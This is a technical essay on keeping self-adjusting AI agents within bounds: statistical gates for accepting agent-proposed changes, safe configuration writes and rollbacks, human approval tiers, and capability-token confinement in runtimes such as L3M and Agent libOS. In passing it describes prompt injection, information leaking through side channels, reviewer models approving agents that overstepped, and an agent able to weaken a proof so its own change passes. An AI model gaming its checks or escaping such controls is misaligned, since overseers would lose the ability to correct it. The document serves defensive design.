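Some tasks can't be replayed. On Terminal-Bench, testing a single rule would have meant rebuilding the whole task environment, so the Self-Healing Harness instead put the rule into effect and counted how many of the next three sessions showed the original failure. It kept the rule if the failure rate was zero or at least five percentage points below the earlier rate. When there was no history, it assumed the failure had happened every time, an earlier rate of 1.

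Suppose the failure really happens in half of all sessions, and the new rule does nothing. Against an assumed rate of 100 percent, a single clean session out of three brings the measured rate down to 67 percent, and the rule passes. It is refused only if all three sessions fail:

P(pass) = 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

So the useless rule passes 87.5 percent of the time. In the actual Terminal-Bench runs, the fallback kept all 70 rules that the agents proposed. It also uses no protected cases, so it can't detect damage to anything else.

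Knowing the true earlier failure rate is not enough to screen out useless rules. If the runtime knew the rate was 50 percent, a rule would need at most one failure in three sessions to pass, and a useless rule would still pass half the time. Watching 20 sessions with the same five-point margin only reduces this to 41 percent, so the margin has to widen as well. If the gate allows at most five failures in 20 sessions, a useless rule passes 2 percent of the time, and a rule that cuts the failure rate to 20 percent passes 80 percent of the time. The drawback is that each rule stays on trial for 20 sessions.

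### Testing one proposal after another

Even a good test makes mistakes if the agent can keep trying. Suppose each test lets a useless change through 5 percent of the time, and the agent makes 20 useless proposals. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. After 100 proposals, it is over 99 percent. Nobody has to be cheating for this to happen, since an agent that keeps guessing will eventually get lucky.

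If the designer knows that there will be 20 tests, a simple solution is to divide a 5 percent error allowance equally, giving each test 0.25 percent. But a self-adjusting agent may keep making proposals for years, so the number of tests isn't known in advance. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead sets an error budget δ for the agent's whole lifetime, and each test uses part of it. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test.

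One of their schedules allows test number k an error of

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), successive terms cancel, and the sum of δ/(k(k + 1)) over all k is exactly δ. The chance that any useless change ever passes is at most the sum of the chances for each test, so it is at most δ, no matter how many proposals the agent makes. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that came before it.

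Every test uses up its share, even if it ends in refusal or is interrupted by a crash, and restarting the runtime mustn't reset k to 1. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to change the counter, just as it can't change the gate, the evaluator or the test data.

### Tests that allow checking at any time

Checking the results repeatedly during a single test also makes a useless change more likely to pass. Suppose a tester runs every task twice, with the current configuration and with the proposed one, and ignores ties. If the change is useless, each remaining task is a coin toss. Five wins out of five happen 3.1 percent of the time, at least seven out of eight 3.5 percent, and at least nine out of 11 3.3 percent. Each would be a reasonable test at the 5 percent level on its own. But if the tester checks after five, eight and 11 of these tasks and stops at the first success, a useless change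 passes 6.3 percent of the time. More checks raise that rate further, and with unlimited checks at a fixed error level, the change is certain to pass eventually.

If a runtime checks its own statistics after every round, an ordinary significance test can produce too many false positives. An anytime-valid test avoids this because its error guarantee holds no matter how often the runtime checks or when it stops.

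One version works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 after every win and halves it after every loss. If the change is useless, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average stake after any number of tasks is still 1, because (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every task and accept the change as soon as the stake reaches 20. In general, keeping the chance of accepting a useless change to at most α requires a stake of 1/α.

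This freedom has a cost. Eight straight wins are needed to reach 20, compared with five in the ordinary test. Combining the bets with the budget above, for δ = 5 percent, gives:

| Test number | Error allowed | Stake required | Straight wins needed | Rough number of tasks if the change wins 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 percent | 40 | 10 | 28 |
| 2 | 0.83 percent | 120 | 12 | 37 |
| 10 | 0.045 percent | 2,200 | 19 | 59 |
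| 20 | 0.012 percent | 8,400 | 23 | 69 |

The last column excludes ties, which would be common if the change affected only a few tasks. Winning 75 percent of the remaining comparisons is also unusually good, and smaller improvements need far more evidence. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, with up to 512 paired observations, their test had a 29 percent chance of detecting a small improvement at the 5 percent significance level. At the level allowed for the tenth proposal, that chance was under 5 percent, and even the best possible test would have had less than a 15 percent chance.

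In one of their simulations, a program adjusted a single setting of a numerical method over 40 rounds of proposals, choosing among seven values. When a quick trial on eight tasks decided which changes to keep, 76.5 percent of runs kept at least one that was not an improvement. When a proper test followed the trial, none of 2,000 runs did. The program then solved 77.7 percent of its tasks instead of 75.8 percent, but the process took 8.9 times as many evaluations.

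In that simulation, however, the lifetime budget had no advantage over an ordinary 5 percent limit on each test, which also prevented every mistake and cost slightly less. In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced mistakes from between 3 and 4 percent of runs to about 0.2 percent, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were keeping changes that had no effect. Runs with the budget also rejected more of the useful changes, so they ended with worse performance. For settings that are easy to reverse, a designer may reasonably prefer the ordinary limit.

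### An anytime-valid gate on a coding agent

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies these methods to an agent that fixes software bugs. The system, SEA, changes what surrounds the language model but not the model's weights. One part of SEA adjusts the agent's step limit, how long it may read code before it has to edit something, and its strategy instructions. The first two are the kind of settings a bounded design would allow.

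SEA tests each proposal by running the current and proposed versions side by side on the same tasks, with matching random seeds and separate copies of the files. The Self-Healing Harness instead compares new scores with old ones. SEA then calculates a lower bound on the improvement that stays valid however often the system checks it, and subtracts a correction for the way a change can alter the conditions of its own test. It accepts the change only if the result is no worse than a small tolerated loss.

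SEA's budget follows a slightly different schedule:

δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 k log²(k + 1))

If the constant were 2, which Sengupta calls the obvious choice, instead of 3.39, the errors would add up to 1.69 times the budget without anyone noticing.

In the reported test on 52 bugs, the gate accepted no changes. The agent still fixed 36 bugs with the gate running, compared with 29 in a control run with every algorithm switched off. Sengupta attributes the difference to luck, because the agent used the control configuration throughout. However, SEA can submit the best fix it has seen, including one from a refused version, so testing the proposed changes may have given the agent extra attempts at each bug. Under either explanation, the gate's decisions about settings didn't produce the gain.

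The full system fixed 34 bugs, five more than the control run, and Sengupta credits its algorithms with the difference. But if luck alone can move the score by seven, a gain of five in a single run is weak evidence. With a second model, the gain was four, also in a single run. The gate on settings affected neither result, because Sengupta had switched it off to save time. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for the rest of the scheduled algorithms.

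Sengupta says the safety of the whole arrangement is also unproven. Each statistical method has a published proof, but the proofs don't cover an agent that generates its own proposals and changes the conditions under which it is tested. The correction for those changed conditions depends on a number that the designer has to supply and that SEA can't reliably measure while running.

### Testing a short menu beforehand

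The coding agent's designer can test all 960 configurations on 20 tasks each for $1,920 before the agent starts work, but shouldn't simply pick the one with the highest score, because that score may be due to luck. If all 960 were equally good and completed 70 percent of tasks, each would have a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08 percent, of getting a perfect score. The chance that at least one of them did so would be 53 percent, even though none was better than the others.

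Twenty tasks are enough to find configurations that fail badly, and the designer can then remove them from the reachable set. To choose among the rest, the designer could run the ten best on 200 new tasks each, for another $200. At a 70 percent success rate, each result would be accurate to within about six percentage points. That would reveal only large differences, but small ones may not be worth measuring.

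These results go out of date when the provider updates a model or the work changes. Replaying some protected cases each month with both the agent's chosen configuration and the one it started with would show whether the change is still worth keeping.

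## Applying a change, recording it and undoing it

Once a change has passed its tests, the runtime has to write it into a configuration that other people and programs also edit. Suppose the runtime reads the coding agent's configuration at 10:00, and an operator lowers the spending cap at 10:01. If the runtime saves its own edited copy at 10:02, the old spending cap comes back without anyone noticing. A safer procedure has six steps:

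1. Read the current configuration and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do.
2. Apply the action to that configuration and validate the result, including any joint limits.
3. Write the result only if the stored configuration still has the same hash.
4. Confirm that the running process has applied it.
5. Record what changed and why.
6. Keep a copy of the last configuration that worked.

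Here the operator's edit changes the hash, so step 3 refuses the write and the runtime starts again with the lower cap in place.

The hash check also prevents two proposals from jointly breaking the combined limit on turns and retries when each respects it alone. Writing the first proposal changes the hash, so the second has to start over and then fails validation. This works only if no other write can happen between comparing the hash and writing the file, which is easiest to guarantee when one program does all the writing.

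### OpenClaw's write procedure

OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* describes a similar procedure for programs that edit the configuration through the gateway. Regular OpenClaw agents can no longer edit the configuration this way, but the safeguards would suit any runtime that writes on an agent's behalf. The caller fetches the configuration and its hash, then sends a patch containing only the fields to change, with the hash as `baseHash`. Once a configuration file exists, the gateway refuses any patch without a matching hash. According to OpenClaw's *Config*, the operator's own command-line edits also go through a running gateway in most cases, so that the gateway remains the only writer.

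Sometimes the connection fails after the caller sends a change, and the caller can't tell whether the gateway saved it. OpenClaw's command-line program then reports that the outcome is uncertain and doesn't retry. A careless retry could do damage if the action moves a setting by one step. For example, if the gateway saved `more_turns`, and the runtime reads the file again and repeats the action, the turn limit goes up two steps, from 20 to 80. Resending the original request with its original hash is safer, because the gateway will refuse it if the first attempt succeeded.

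The hash check doesn't detect when a caller has misread the file. Suppose a configuration lists 40 people who may message the agent, but the tool's output is cut off and the model sees only the first 30. If the model adds one name and sends back 31, it removes ten people, and the hash still matches. A patch in OpenClaw replaces most lists outright, so the gateway rejects any patch that removes entries unless the caller names that exact list, not just a branch above it, in a field called `replacePaths`. OpenClaw's stated reason for this rule is truncated reads.

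OpenClaw's *Configuration* also describes a cruder check on the whole file. The gateway refuses a write that shrinks the file by more than half, unless the write explicitly allows destructive changes, and tries to save the refused version next to the real one for inspection. This catches a program that sends a fragment in place of the full configuration, but a write that loses 45 percent of the file gets through. The check also won't stop an attacker who switches off an approval, since that may change only a few characters. The allowlist has to stop that edit before it reaches the gateway.

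### Saved and applied changes

A saved change may not take effect immediately, because OpenClaw's gateway may have to restart a component or wait for active work to finish. The `config.set` call confirms only that the gateway has saved the file, while `config.patch` waits until the running gateway has applied the change. If the gateway saves a change but can't apply it, the caller gets an error indicating this. Sending the same patch again may have no effect, because the file already contains the change.

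OpenClaw's *Config hot reload* describes how to check whether a saved change has been applied. While a change is pending, the gateway reports different hashes for the applied and saved configurations. A self-adjusting runtime should wait for the two hashes to match before it measures anything. Otherwise it may run the next 20 tasks on the old settings and attribute the results to the new ones.

The gateway's reply to a patch also lists the settings that changed. A runtime that applied `more_retries` can check that the list contains only the retry setting.

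### When a change should take effect

Awaken, an agent runtime written in Rust, applies configuration changes only to new runs. Awaken's *Hot-Tune Prompts* explains that the server validates a new configuration and publishes it in one step, but a run already in progress keeps a snapshot of its starting configuration until it ends.

With snapshots, each result belongs to a single configuration, so results from before and after a change can be compared. Snapshots also preserve limits on a single task. The coding agent's joint limit allows at most 160 model calls per task in any configuration, but changing the settings during a task could break it. Suppose a task starts with 40 turns and three retries and makes 156 calls in its first 39 turns. If the settings then change to 160 turns with no retries, the task has 121 turns left and can make 277 calls in total, even though each configuration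 satisfies the limit.

With snapshots, a change can't help the task that prompted it. If an agent's context overflows 20 minutes into a six-hour task, the task has to continue with the old compaction threshold or start again. Snapshots also delay restrictions. Awaken's configuration includes permission rules and the list of allowed tools, so an operator who takes a tool away from a misbehaving agent must also cancel its active runs.

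In OpenClaw, a turn that has started generally keeps its runtime, but narrowing a role's access immediately stops any work that depended on the removed access. Restoring the access doesn't restart that work, and work already running gains no new access when a role is widened. The coding agent's designer could make a similar distinction by applying an operator's restrictions immediately and making the agent's own changes wait for the next task.

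### What to record

A record of one change might look like this:

```
time       Tuesday 14:20
action     more_retries
change     retries 0 -> 1
counts     30 failed calls in the last 20 tasks
reason     "the provider keeps timing out" (model's text)
approval   automatic
hash       a41f -> 9c07
applied    14:21
```

The runtime writes the record, and the agent can't edit it. The record lists the counts and the model's reason on separate lines because only the counts are hard evidence. The runtime should create the entry before applying the change and complete it afterwards, so that a crash in between leaves an unfinished entry instead of an unexplained change.

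With only a log of changes, someone would have to use the timestamps to work out which settings produced a particular result. Awaken avoids this by storing the prompt and settings with the trace of every run. Its guide suggests running the same request before and after a change and comparing the two traces. This is a good way to see what the agent did differently, but one pair of runs is too few to show that the change helped.

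### Undoing a change

OpenClaw has two fallbacks for a broken configuration. If an edit makes the file invalid while the gateway is running, the gateway ignores the edit and keeps using the last configuration it accepted. The gateway also saves a last-known-good copy after each successful start, but restores it only when an operator runs a repair command. If the file is still invalid at the next start and automatic migration can't fix it, the gateway won't start, so a bad edit may do no harm until then.

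According to OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks*, the repair command keeps up to 32 broken versions of each file, so an operator can still recover the intended edit. The gateway also won't treat a configuration as good if it contains a placeholder such as `***` where a password should be. A program could easily introduce such a placeholder by reading a configuration with its secrets hidden and saving it back.

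"Good" here means only that the gateway started. A configuration with no retries starts normally but may then keep failing tasks. A self-adjusting runtime therefore needs its own copy of the last configuration that passed its protected cases.

Code outside the agent should decide when to restore that copy, because a bad change may leave the agent unable to work. Restoring the copy can require less evidence than keeping a change, because going back to a proven configuration by mistake does little harm. For example, three failed tasks in a row are weak evidence that a change was harmful, but they can be enough to trigger a restore.

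Restoring the whole file would also undo any changes other people have made since. Suppose the agent raises its turn limit from 20 to 40 on Monday and an operator lowers it to 10 on Tuesday. A rollback on Wednesday shouldn't put it back to 20. OpenClaw's command line can make a write conditional on a setting's current value. With a similar check, the runtime would restore 20 only if the limit were still 40, so the operator's limit of 10 would stay in place.

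Undoing changes out of order can break a joint limit. Suppose an agent has 80 turns and one retry per turn, gives up the retry, and then moves to 160 turns. If the runtime undoes only the first change, the agent has 160 turns with one retry each, which allows 320 calls. The runtime must either validate a rollback like any other change or undo the latest change first.

Operators also need a way to stop all changes while they investigate. In OpenClaw, an environment variable on the host makes the configuration read-only, and no edit to the configuration can switch off this protection.

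### Changes that keep reversing each other

The `choose` rule moves each setting in only one direction, so the settings can't oscillate, but the rule also never removes a retry that the agent no longer needs. Suppose the designer adds a counterpart that removes a retry whenever fewer than five calls have failed in the last 20 tasks. A call counts as failed only if its retries fail too.

The runtime reviews the counts every hour, after 20 tasks with 300 model calls between them. The provider fails one attempt in ten at random, so on average 30 calls fail with no retries and three fail with one retry. Starting from one retry, with average luck:

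1. Three calls fail, which is fewer than five, so the rule lowers retries to zero.
2. Thirty calls fail, so the rule raises retries to one.
3. Three calls fail, so the rule lowers retries to zero.
4. Thirty calls fail, so the rule raises retries to one.

This continues for as long as the provider has the fault. Few calls fail in the first and third hours because the retry is working, but the rule treats the low count as a sign that the retry is unnecessary. An average of 16.5 calls fail per hour, compared with three if the setting had stayed at one.

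A cooldown is a minimum wait between changes. With a six-hour cooldown, the setting changes less often, but the agent still spends half its time without retries. Cooldowns help more with brief faults, which may end before the agent can make a second change.

Separate thresholds for raising and lowering work better here. If the rule adds a retry at five failures but removes one only at zero, three failures don't change the setting. With one retry, the probability of an hour without any failed calls is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the rule would still wrongly remove the retry by chance about once every 20 hours. Requiring two such hours in a row reduces this to about once every 18 days.

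A cap on changes per day limits the damage from oscillation, but it may leave the setting at a bad value. In the trace above, a cap of two ends the day at one retry, while a cap of three ends it at zero and the agent loses 30 calls an hour until midnight. When the agent reaches the cap, the runtime should restore the last configuration known to work and alert someone.

The designer could also remove the cause by counting first attempts that fail. That count averages 30 whether or not the agent retries, so changing the setting no longer changes the measurement. The rule can then choose the number of retries directly:

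| First attempts that fail, out of 300 | Retries |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 |
| 5 to 38 | 1 |
| 39 to 76 | 2 |
| 77 or more | 3 |

This keeps the expected number of failed calls below five in every row except the last. The calculation assumes that attempts fail independently, which is often wrong. If the provider is down for ten minutes, three immediate retries will probably fail too.

In July 2026, OpenClaw limited each client to three configuration writes a minute and required 30 seconds between restarts. These limits keep a faulty program from overwhelming the gateway, but three writes a minute is 4,320 a day, so they wouldn't stop the hourly oscillation above.

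### Where a person's approval fits

If a change needs a person's approval, the runtime asks for it after validation and before the write. The person may take hours to answer, so the request should include the hash of the configuration it was based on. If the configuration no longer matches that hash when the person approves, the runtime validates the change again, and asks for approval again if the result would differ from what the person approved.

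Asking about every change would waste people's attention. Blacklight, a tool that uses an AI agent to defend web servers, decides when to ask mainly by how easily an operator could reverse the action. Its actions affect servers and not the agent's own settings, but the five tiers in rfxn's *Action Tiers & Safety Gates* carry over easily:

| Tier | Example in Blacklight | What Blacklight does | Similar step for the coding agent |
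|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Inspect a log | Runs it automatically | Read the failure counts |
| Reversible, low risk | Block an internet address | Runs it and gives the operator 15 minutes to veto it | `compact_earlier` |
| Reversible, high impact | Add a rule that filters all web requests | Shows the exact change and waits for approval | Edit the standing instructions |
| Destructive | Remove a scheduled job | Makes a backup and asks about each action separately | Erase the agent's saved notes |
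| Unknown | Run a command outside the known set | Refuses unless the operator overrides it | `disable_shell_approval` |

The agent proposes each action's tier, but code enforces minimums. For example, every cleaning action counts as destructive, even if the agent labels it automatic. A self-adjusting runtime can instead store the tier next to each action in its menu, so the agent has no influence over it.

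The veto applies only after Blacklight has made the change, and there may be nobody available to use it overnight. It therefore suits only changes that could safely stay in place until morning. The override for unknown actions doesn't belong in bounded self-adjustment, because it could let one hurried operator permit anything. If an action is missing from the menu, a developer should have to add it. The documentation gives no measurements of how well the tiers work.

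Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, also use reversibility to decide which of an agent's actions need review, but note that undoing an action cannot recall anything that has already left the machine.

Explicit approval protects little if people approve nearly everything. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which appeared by late March 2026, reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since careful users would also accept 93 percent if that share of the requests were harmless.

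Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives better evidence. By then the approval rate was 97 percent. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

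Anthropic was using these results to promote auto mode, in which a model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The testers may also have been less careful than people protecting their own files, because a mistake in the test environment couldn't hurt them. Even so, the drop within sessions is a good reason to ask for approval rarely. But most testers missed the command even early on, so asking rarely isn't enough to make approval a reliable safeguard for authority settings.

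People may review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, though they may have disliked many of them without thinking them dangerous. A designer could try combining a week's proposed instruction changes into one request, as long as the approver can still reject each change separately.

The request should show the exact change before the agent's reason for it, since the reason may be persuasive but wrong. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the model that reviews actions in auto mode, to keep the agent from talking it into a bad decision. That reviewer still approved 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

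Auto mode also limits an agent's retries. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands control back to a person, or ends the process if nobody is there. A gate for settings could likewise stop accepting proposals after a few refusals. The agent would keep working with its current configuration until someone read the log.

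## Letting the agent add tools without adding authority

A fixed menu stops an agent from building anything its designer didn't foresee. Suppose the coding agent has to collect every comment marked TODO in a large project. Without a suitable tool, it opens the files one at a time, and each file takes at least one model call and some room in the context window. A 20-line program could do the same work in one step, and the agent could reuse it later. But the menu has no entry for creating tools, and an entry that ran any code the agent wrote would give that code access to everything the runtime's own process can reach.

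Some designs keep the agent's authority fixed while letting its list of tools grow. The agent may write any number of tools, as long as none can affect anything the agent couldn't already affect.

### Capability tokens

Most programs get their authority from whoever starts them. A text editor that Alice starts can open every file she can, even if she wants to edit only one, and so can any extension she has installed.

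A capability token is a value inside a program that both identifies a resource and permits its use. Code needs a token for a folder to read it, no matter who started the program. Ordinary permissions instead check whether the user is on a list of people allowed access. The idea of capabilities goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn.

Tokens are useful only if code can't make its own. A holder may pass a token on or make a weaker copy, such as a read-only token from one that also permits writing, but never a stronger one. An auditor can then find the most a piece of code could affect by listing the tokens it receives, without reading the code.

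Tokens also help with an old problem called the confused deputy, in which a program with broad authority uses it for someone who has less. For example, a printing service that can read every file might print a confidential one for any user who types its name. If users had to provide a token for the file instead of its name, only those entitled to read the file could print it. Eisenach and colleagues describe prompt injection as the same problem with a language model as the deputy. Injected text can still cause the model to misuse the tokens it has, but tokens limit the damage.

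### How L3M hands out tokens

L3M, the runtime that Eisenach and colleagues built at Amazon and described in September 2026, carries tokens into every operation. They wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language whose compiler can also check mathematical proofs. It works as follows:

1. A person writes a grant, which lists what the agent may reach, such as certain folders, Git branches and web hosts. The agent can't edit its own grant.
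2. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each authority in the grant. Each token carries its own limits, so a network token contains the list of permitted hosts.
3. L3M offers the model only the tools that these tokens cover. An agent without a network token never sees the tool for fetching web pages.
4. When the model calls a tool, the tool passes the token to the function that does the work.
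5. The code that makes the system call checks the token's limits again.

Every function that touches files, processes, the network, Git or the model takes a token as an argument. For example, a simplified call to fetch a page is `fetch(network_token, request)`. Code that leaves out the token doesn't compile, and only the module that defines network tokens can construct one. Each build runs a check for attempts to get around the token requirement, such as calling a forbidden function under another name.

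### A program's type as its permission request

In many languages, every function has a type that describes what it takes in and what it returns. L3M uses Lean's types to describe which kinds of effect a program may have as well. The agent can write its TODO counter as an ordinary file, `todos.lean`, and declare that it reads files and does nothing else. At the agent's next start, L3M checks the program before offering it as a tool:

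1. The program must be a single expression built from functions that L3M accepts as safe. It can't construct tokens, call the operating system directly or rely on unproved assumptions of its own.
2. Its type must declare every kind of effect it uses. If the program fetches a web page but declares only file reading, it doesn't compile.
3. The declared effects must be among the kinds open to programs, and the agent must already hold tokens that cover them.

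L3M checks the file's form before compiling it because compiling Lean source can run code, and rejecting the program afterwards wouldn't undo what that code did.

If a program passes the check, it runs with the agent's own tokens. It can't call the model, open a shell or compile other code. It can start helper agents if the grant allows it, but no helper can have more authority than the agent.

The declared effects also determine whether a call needs review. The TODO counter only reads files, so it runs without review. Every call to a program that signs requests to Amazon's cloud needs review, because L3M can't undo those requests and no token limits them.

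A person can read the declaration without reading the program, but the declaration is coarse. "Reads files" covers every folder in the agent's file token, so a reviewer has to look at the grant to learn which files the TODO counter could open.

### What the theorems cover

Eisenach and colleagues list seven main guarantees. Each has a theorem that Lean has checked against the code L3M runs, and each also depends on something outside its theorem:

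| Guarantee | What the theorem proves | What it leaves to the build, other code or people |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A path can't climb out of the agent's folders | Code that runs at each access has to refuse links pointing elsewhere |
| Delegation | A new helper's grant stays within its parent's, and no agent grants itself anything | A person can still grant more later |
| Tokens | L3M creates tokens only for authorities in the grant | The build check stops other code from forging tokens |
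| Spending | A parent can't lend out more model calls than it has | The proof covers one batch of loans, without later loans or repayments |
| New programs | Every function a program names directly is on the accepted list | L3M trusts Lean's compiler and the code behind those functions |
| Review | Under the default setting, a tool always gets a review if L3M can't undo its effects and no token limits them | The reviewing model, or a person, may approve something harmful |
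| Undo | Restoring a recorded edit brings back the old contents | Git has to return the contents it stored |

The delegation theorem resembles the earlier invariant that no helper gains a permission the original agent lacked. The plain version is false for L3M because a helper may use its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. Even the first helper can therefore exceed that grant as written. Eisenach and colleagues proved the counterexample and then a corrected bound that counts those branches. An informal check could easily have missed the counterexample.

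For spending, let p be what a parent has to lend, cᵢ the limit of each helper and r what the parent keeps. The theorem says that

c₁ + c₂ + … + r ≤ p

A parent with 100 model calls that lends 30 to one helper and 50 to another can keep at most 20.

The row on new programs matters most for adding tools, but it is one of the weakest. The theorem concerns the names that appear in a program. It doesn't show that the accepted functions behave as intended, or that a malicious file can't affect the machine while L3M is loading it. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks together provide full confinement. They support this with tests but haven't proved it, and no theorem covers a whole session.

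L3M's confinement argument also depends on trusting the Linux kernel, Git, six small C files and the person who writes the first grant. That person can grant an authority called `wild`, which includes an unsandboxed shell. The argument doesn't cover an agent with that shell.

### Dividing the work between agents

An agent that is allowed to read private files and use the network can write a tool that reads the files and sends them out. The tool adds no authority because the agent could already do both, so keeping the agent's authority fixed is not enough to prevent the leak.

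L3M uses separation of duties, which splits a harmful sequence of steps between parties so that none can complete it alone. L3M builds in some of these splits. For example, an agent may edit a Makefile, a file of build commands, but an ordinary Makefile runs only after a person approves it. L3M stores a hash of the approved files, so any later edit cancels the approval.

Other splits are patterns that a designer can choose. One agent might write and compile a program that only another agent can run. To protect private source code, one agent could read the code without network access and send questions by internal mail to a researcher agent that has network access but can't see the code. Let S be the source code, M all the mail the private agent sends, E everything the researcher sends to the outside world, and Z the information that is public anyway. If the mail has a fixed length of k bytes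 and the researcher learns about the code in no other way, then

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The researcher can't reveal more about the code than it received, however many web pages it visits.

At most 1,600 bits can leak through 200 bytes of mail. That is negligible compared with a large codebase, but it is enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. The bound fails if the private agent can signal through the timing or number of its letters, and L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on the information sent.

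L3M can also keep hostile instructions from reaching the main agent, as the isolated log readers described earlier do. The agent writes a tool that gives a web page to a helper with an empty grant and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in reply. A malicious page can therefore pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the main agent per call.

Separation matters even more if agents help improve L3M itself. A change that breaks a theorem doesn't compile, but an agent that can edit the theorem can weaken it until the change passes. Eisenach and colleagues therefore say that someone other than the optimising agent must control the specification and the evaluation criteria, for the same reason that a bounded design keeps the evaluator off the allowlist.

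### What the limits cost on Terminal-Bench

To measure how much work agents can do under these limits, Eisenach and colleagues ran 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0.0 three times each, using Claude Opus 5 throughout. For comparison, they ran Claude Code with its permission checks switched off.

L3M ran both with and without a shell, which lets an agent run arbitrary commands. Without the shell, the agent had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or whose reach was limited in advance by a token.

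| Set-up | Tasks solved within three attempts | Model calls per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5 percent | 53.0 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7 percent | 53.2 |
| L3M with a shell and review, unresolved disputes approved | 40.5 percent | 100.9 |
| L3M with a shell and review, unresolved disputes refused | 43.2 percent | 107.3 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0 percent | 53.3 |
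| L3M without a shell or self-written tools | 24.3 percent | 41.5 |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that agents without the shell can do about two thirds of what they can do with it. That is true for the number of tasks completed, but the share is only a little over half for successful attempts, with 18 without the shell and 34 with it.

These runs provide very little evidence that adding tools made the agents more capable. The score was 2.7 percentage points higher when the agent could write its own tools, a difference of one task out of 37. Five of the 18 successful attempts used such a tool, though nobody had tuned the instructions to encourage tool writing. Successful attempts took more model calls on average when the agent could write tools, although saving calls is a main reason to write one. The averages may cover different tasks, so this doesn't show that the tools wasted calls.

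The gap between L3M and Claude Code has several possible causes. Only Claude Code's shell could reach the network, and L3M was an untuned first version. The choice of tasks may also have favoured Claude Code, since it included only those that an earlier Claude Code run had finished in a median of an hour or less.

In the runs with review, a second model evaluated each shell command and could debate it with the agent for another round. Around 90 percent of commands were ultimately judged safe. In about 6 percent of cases the agent switched to a safer tool, and 2.4 percent ended in a dispute that would normally go to a person. Review increased model calls per attempt by roughly 85 percent and made no clear difference to the success rate.

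These runs measure the cost of the limits. They don't show whether the limits would hold up against an attacker.

### Checking every operation in Agent libOS

L3M rejects a bad program before it runs. Agent libOS, a runtime from Tsinghua University that first appeared in June 2026, instead checks each operation as a tool attempts it. Agents can write tools in TypeScript, and these tools reach the runtime through a single function, `libos.syscall`.

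In Agent libOS, each agent process has a set of tools that the model can see and a separate set of capabilities, which specify the operations permitted on each resource. When the agent writes a tool or loads a skill (a package of instructions and tools), the visible tools can change, but the process's capabilities over existing resources don't. The agent may still receive access to something it has just created.

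*Agent libOS* gives the condition for an operation r by a process p as a conjunction, which in slightly simplified form is:

```
admit(p, r) = running(p)
          and has_capability(p, r)
          and within_task_limits(p, r)
          and allowed_by_policy_or_person(p, r)
          and within_budget(p, r)
```

All the conditions must be true, so a person's approval can't make up for a missing capability. The runtime checks them at the operation itself, because a new tool could bypass a check inside the built-in file-writing tool by calling the underlying write function directly.

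The same rule applies when somebody restores an agent from a saved copy. The copy may include a permission that an operator has since withdrawn, so Agent libOS restores only the permissions that are still valid. Any runtime that undoes changes needs this protection, because otherwise a rollback can increase the agent's authority.

Agent libOS also labels data by sensitivity and checks whether a recipient may receive it, so it can block a tool from sending a private file to a website even if the agent may read the file and use the website. L3M has a design for this kind of tracking, but the current version doesn't implement it.

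The main safety test ran 33 scripted tasks, some of which attempted forbidden actions through new skills, generated tools or helper agents. The full runtime completed every task, allowed none of the forbidden actions and blocked no legitimate ones. Three simpler designs, including one that asked for confirmation in the tool instead of at the operation, were safe on only 13 of the 33 tasks. Those designs were deliberately basic, so they don't fairly represent commercial products.

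The researcher also removed parts of Agent libOS one at a time. Two unauthorised actions got through without the separation between agents' memories, and one got through without the limits on helpers' authority. Removing approval at the operation let nothing harmful through, so these tests don't show how much that part contributes.

Fewer runs used a real model. All 12 runs of four longer workflows were safe and completed their tasks, but a system that fails 20 percent of the time would still have about a 7 percent chance of completing 12 runs without a failure.

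In another 15 pairs of runs, one version showed the model every tool at once, and the other revealed tools only when the model loaded the relevant skill. Both versions completed all 15 tasks. Revealing tools gradually cut the average input from about 104,000 to 71,000 tokens but raised the average number of model calls from 3.7 to 6.6. Both versions had the same capabilities, so hiding a tool mainly affects how many tokens and model calls a run uses.

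Because Agent libOS can't guarantee safe reasoning, a hostile document can still persuade the agent to do something harmful that its task permits. The runtime also isn't an operating-system sandbox, so a shell or other native program that the agent is allowed to start can act outside the runtime's checks.

### Admitting tools on their results

A tool can stay within the agent's authority and still be useless. *Library Drift*, by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, describes how an agent's collection of skills can grow until the agent retrieves the wrong ones and stops improving. The paper cites an evaluation called SkillsBench, in which skills written by people raised scores by 16.2 percentage points and skills written by models didn't raise them at all.

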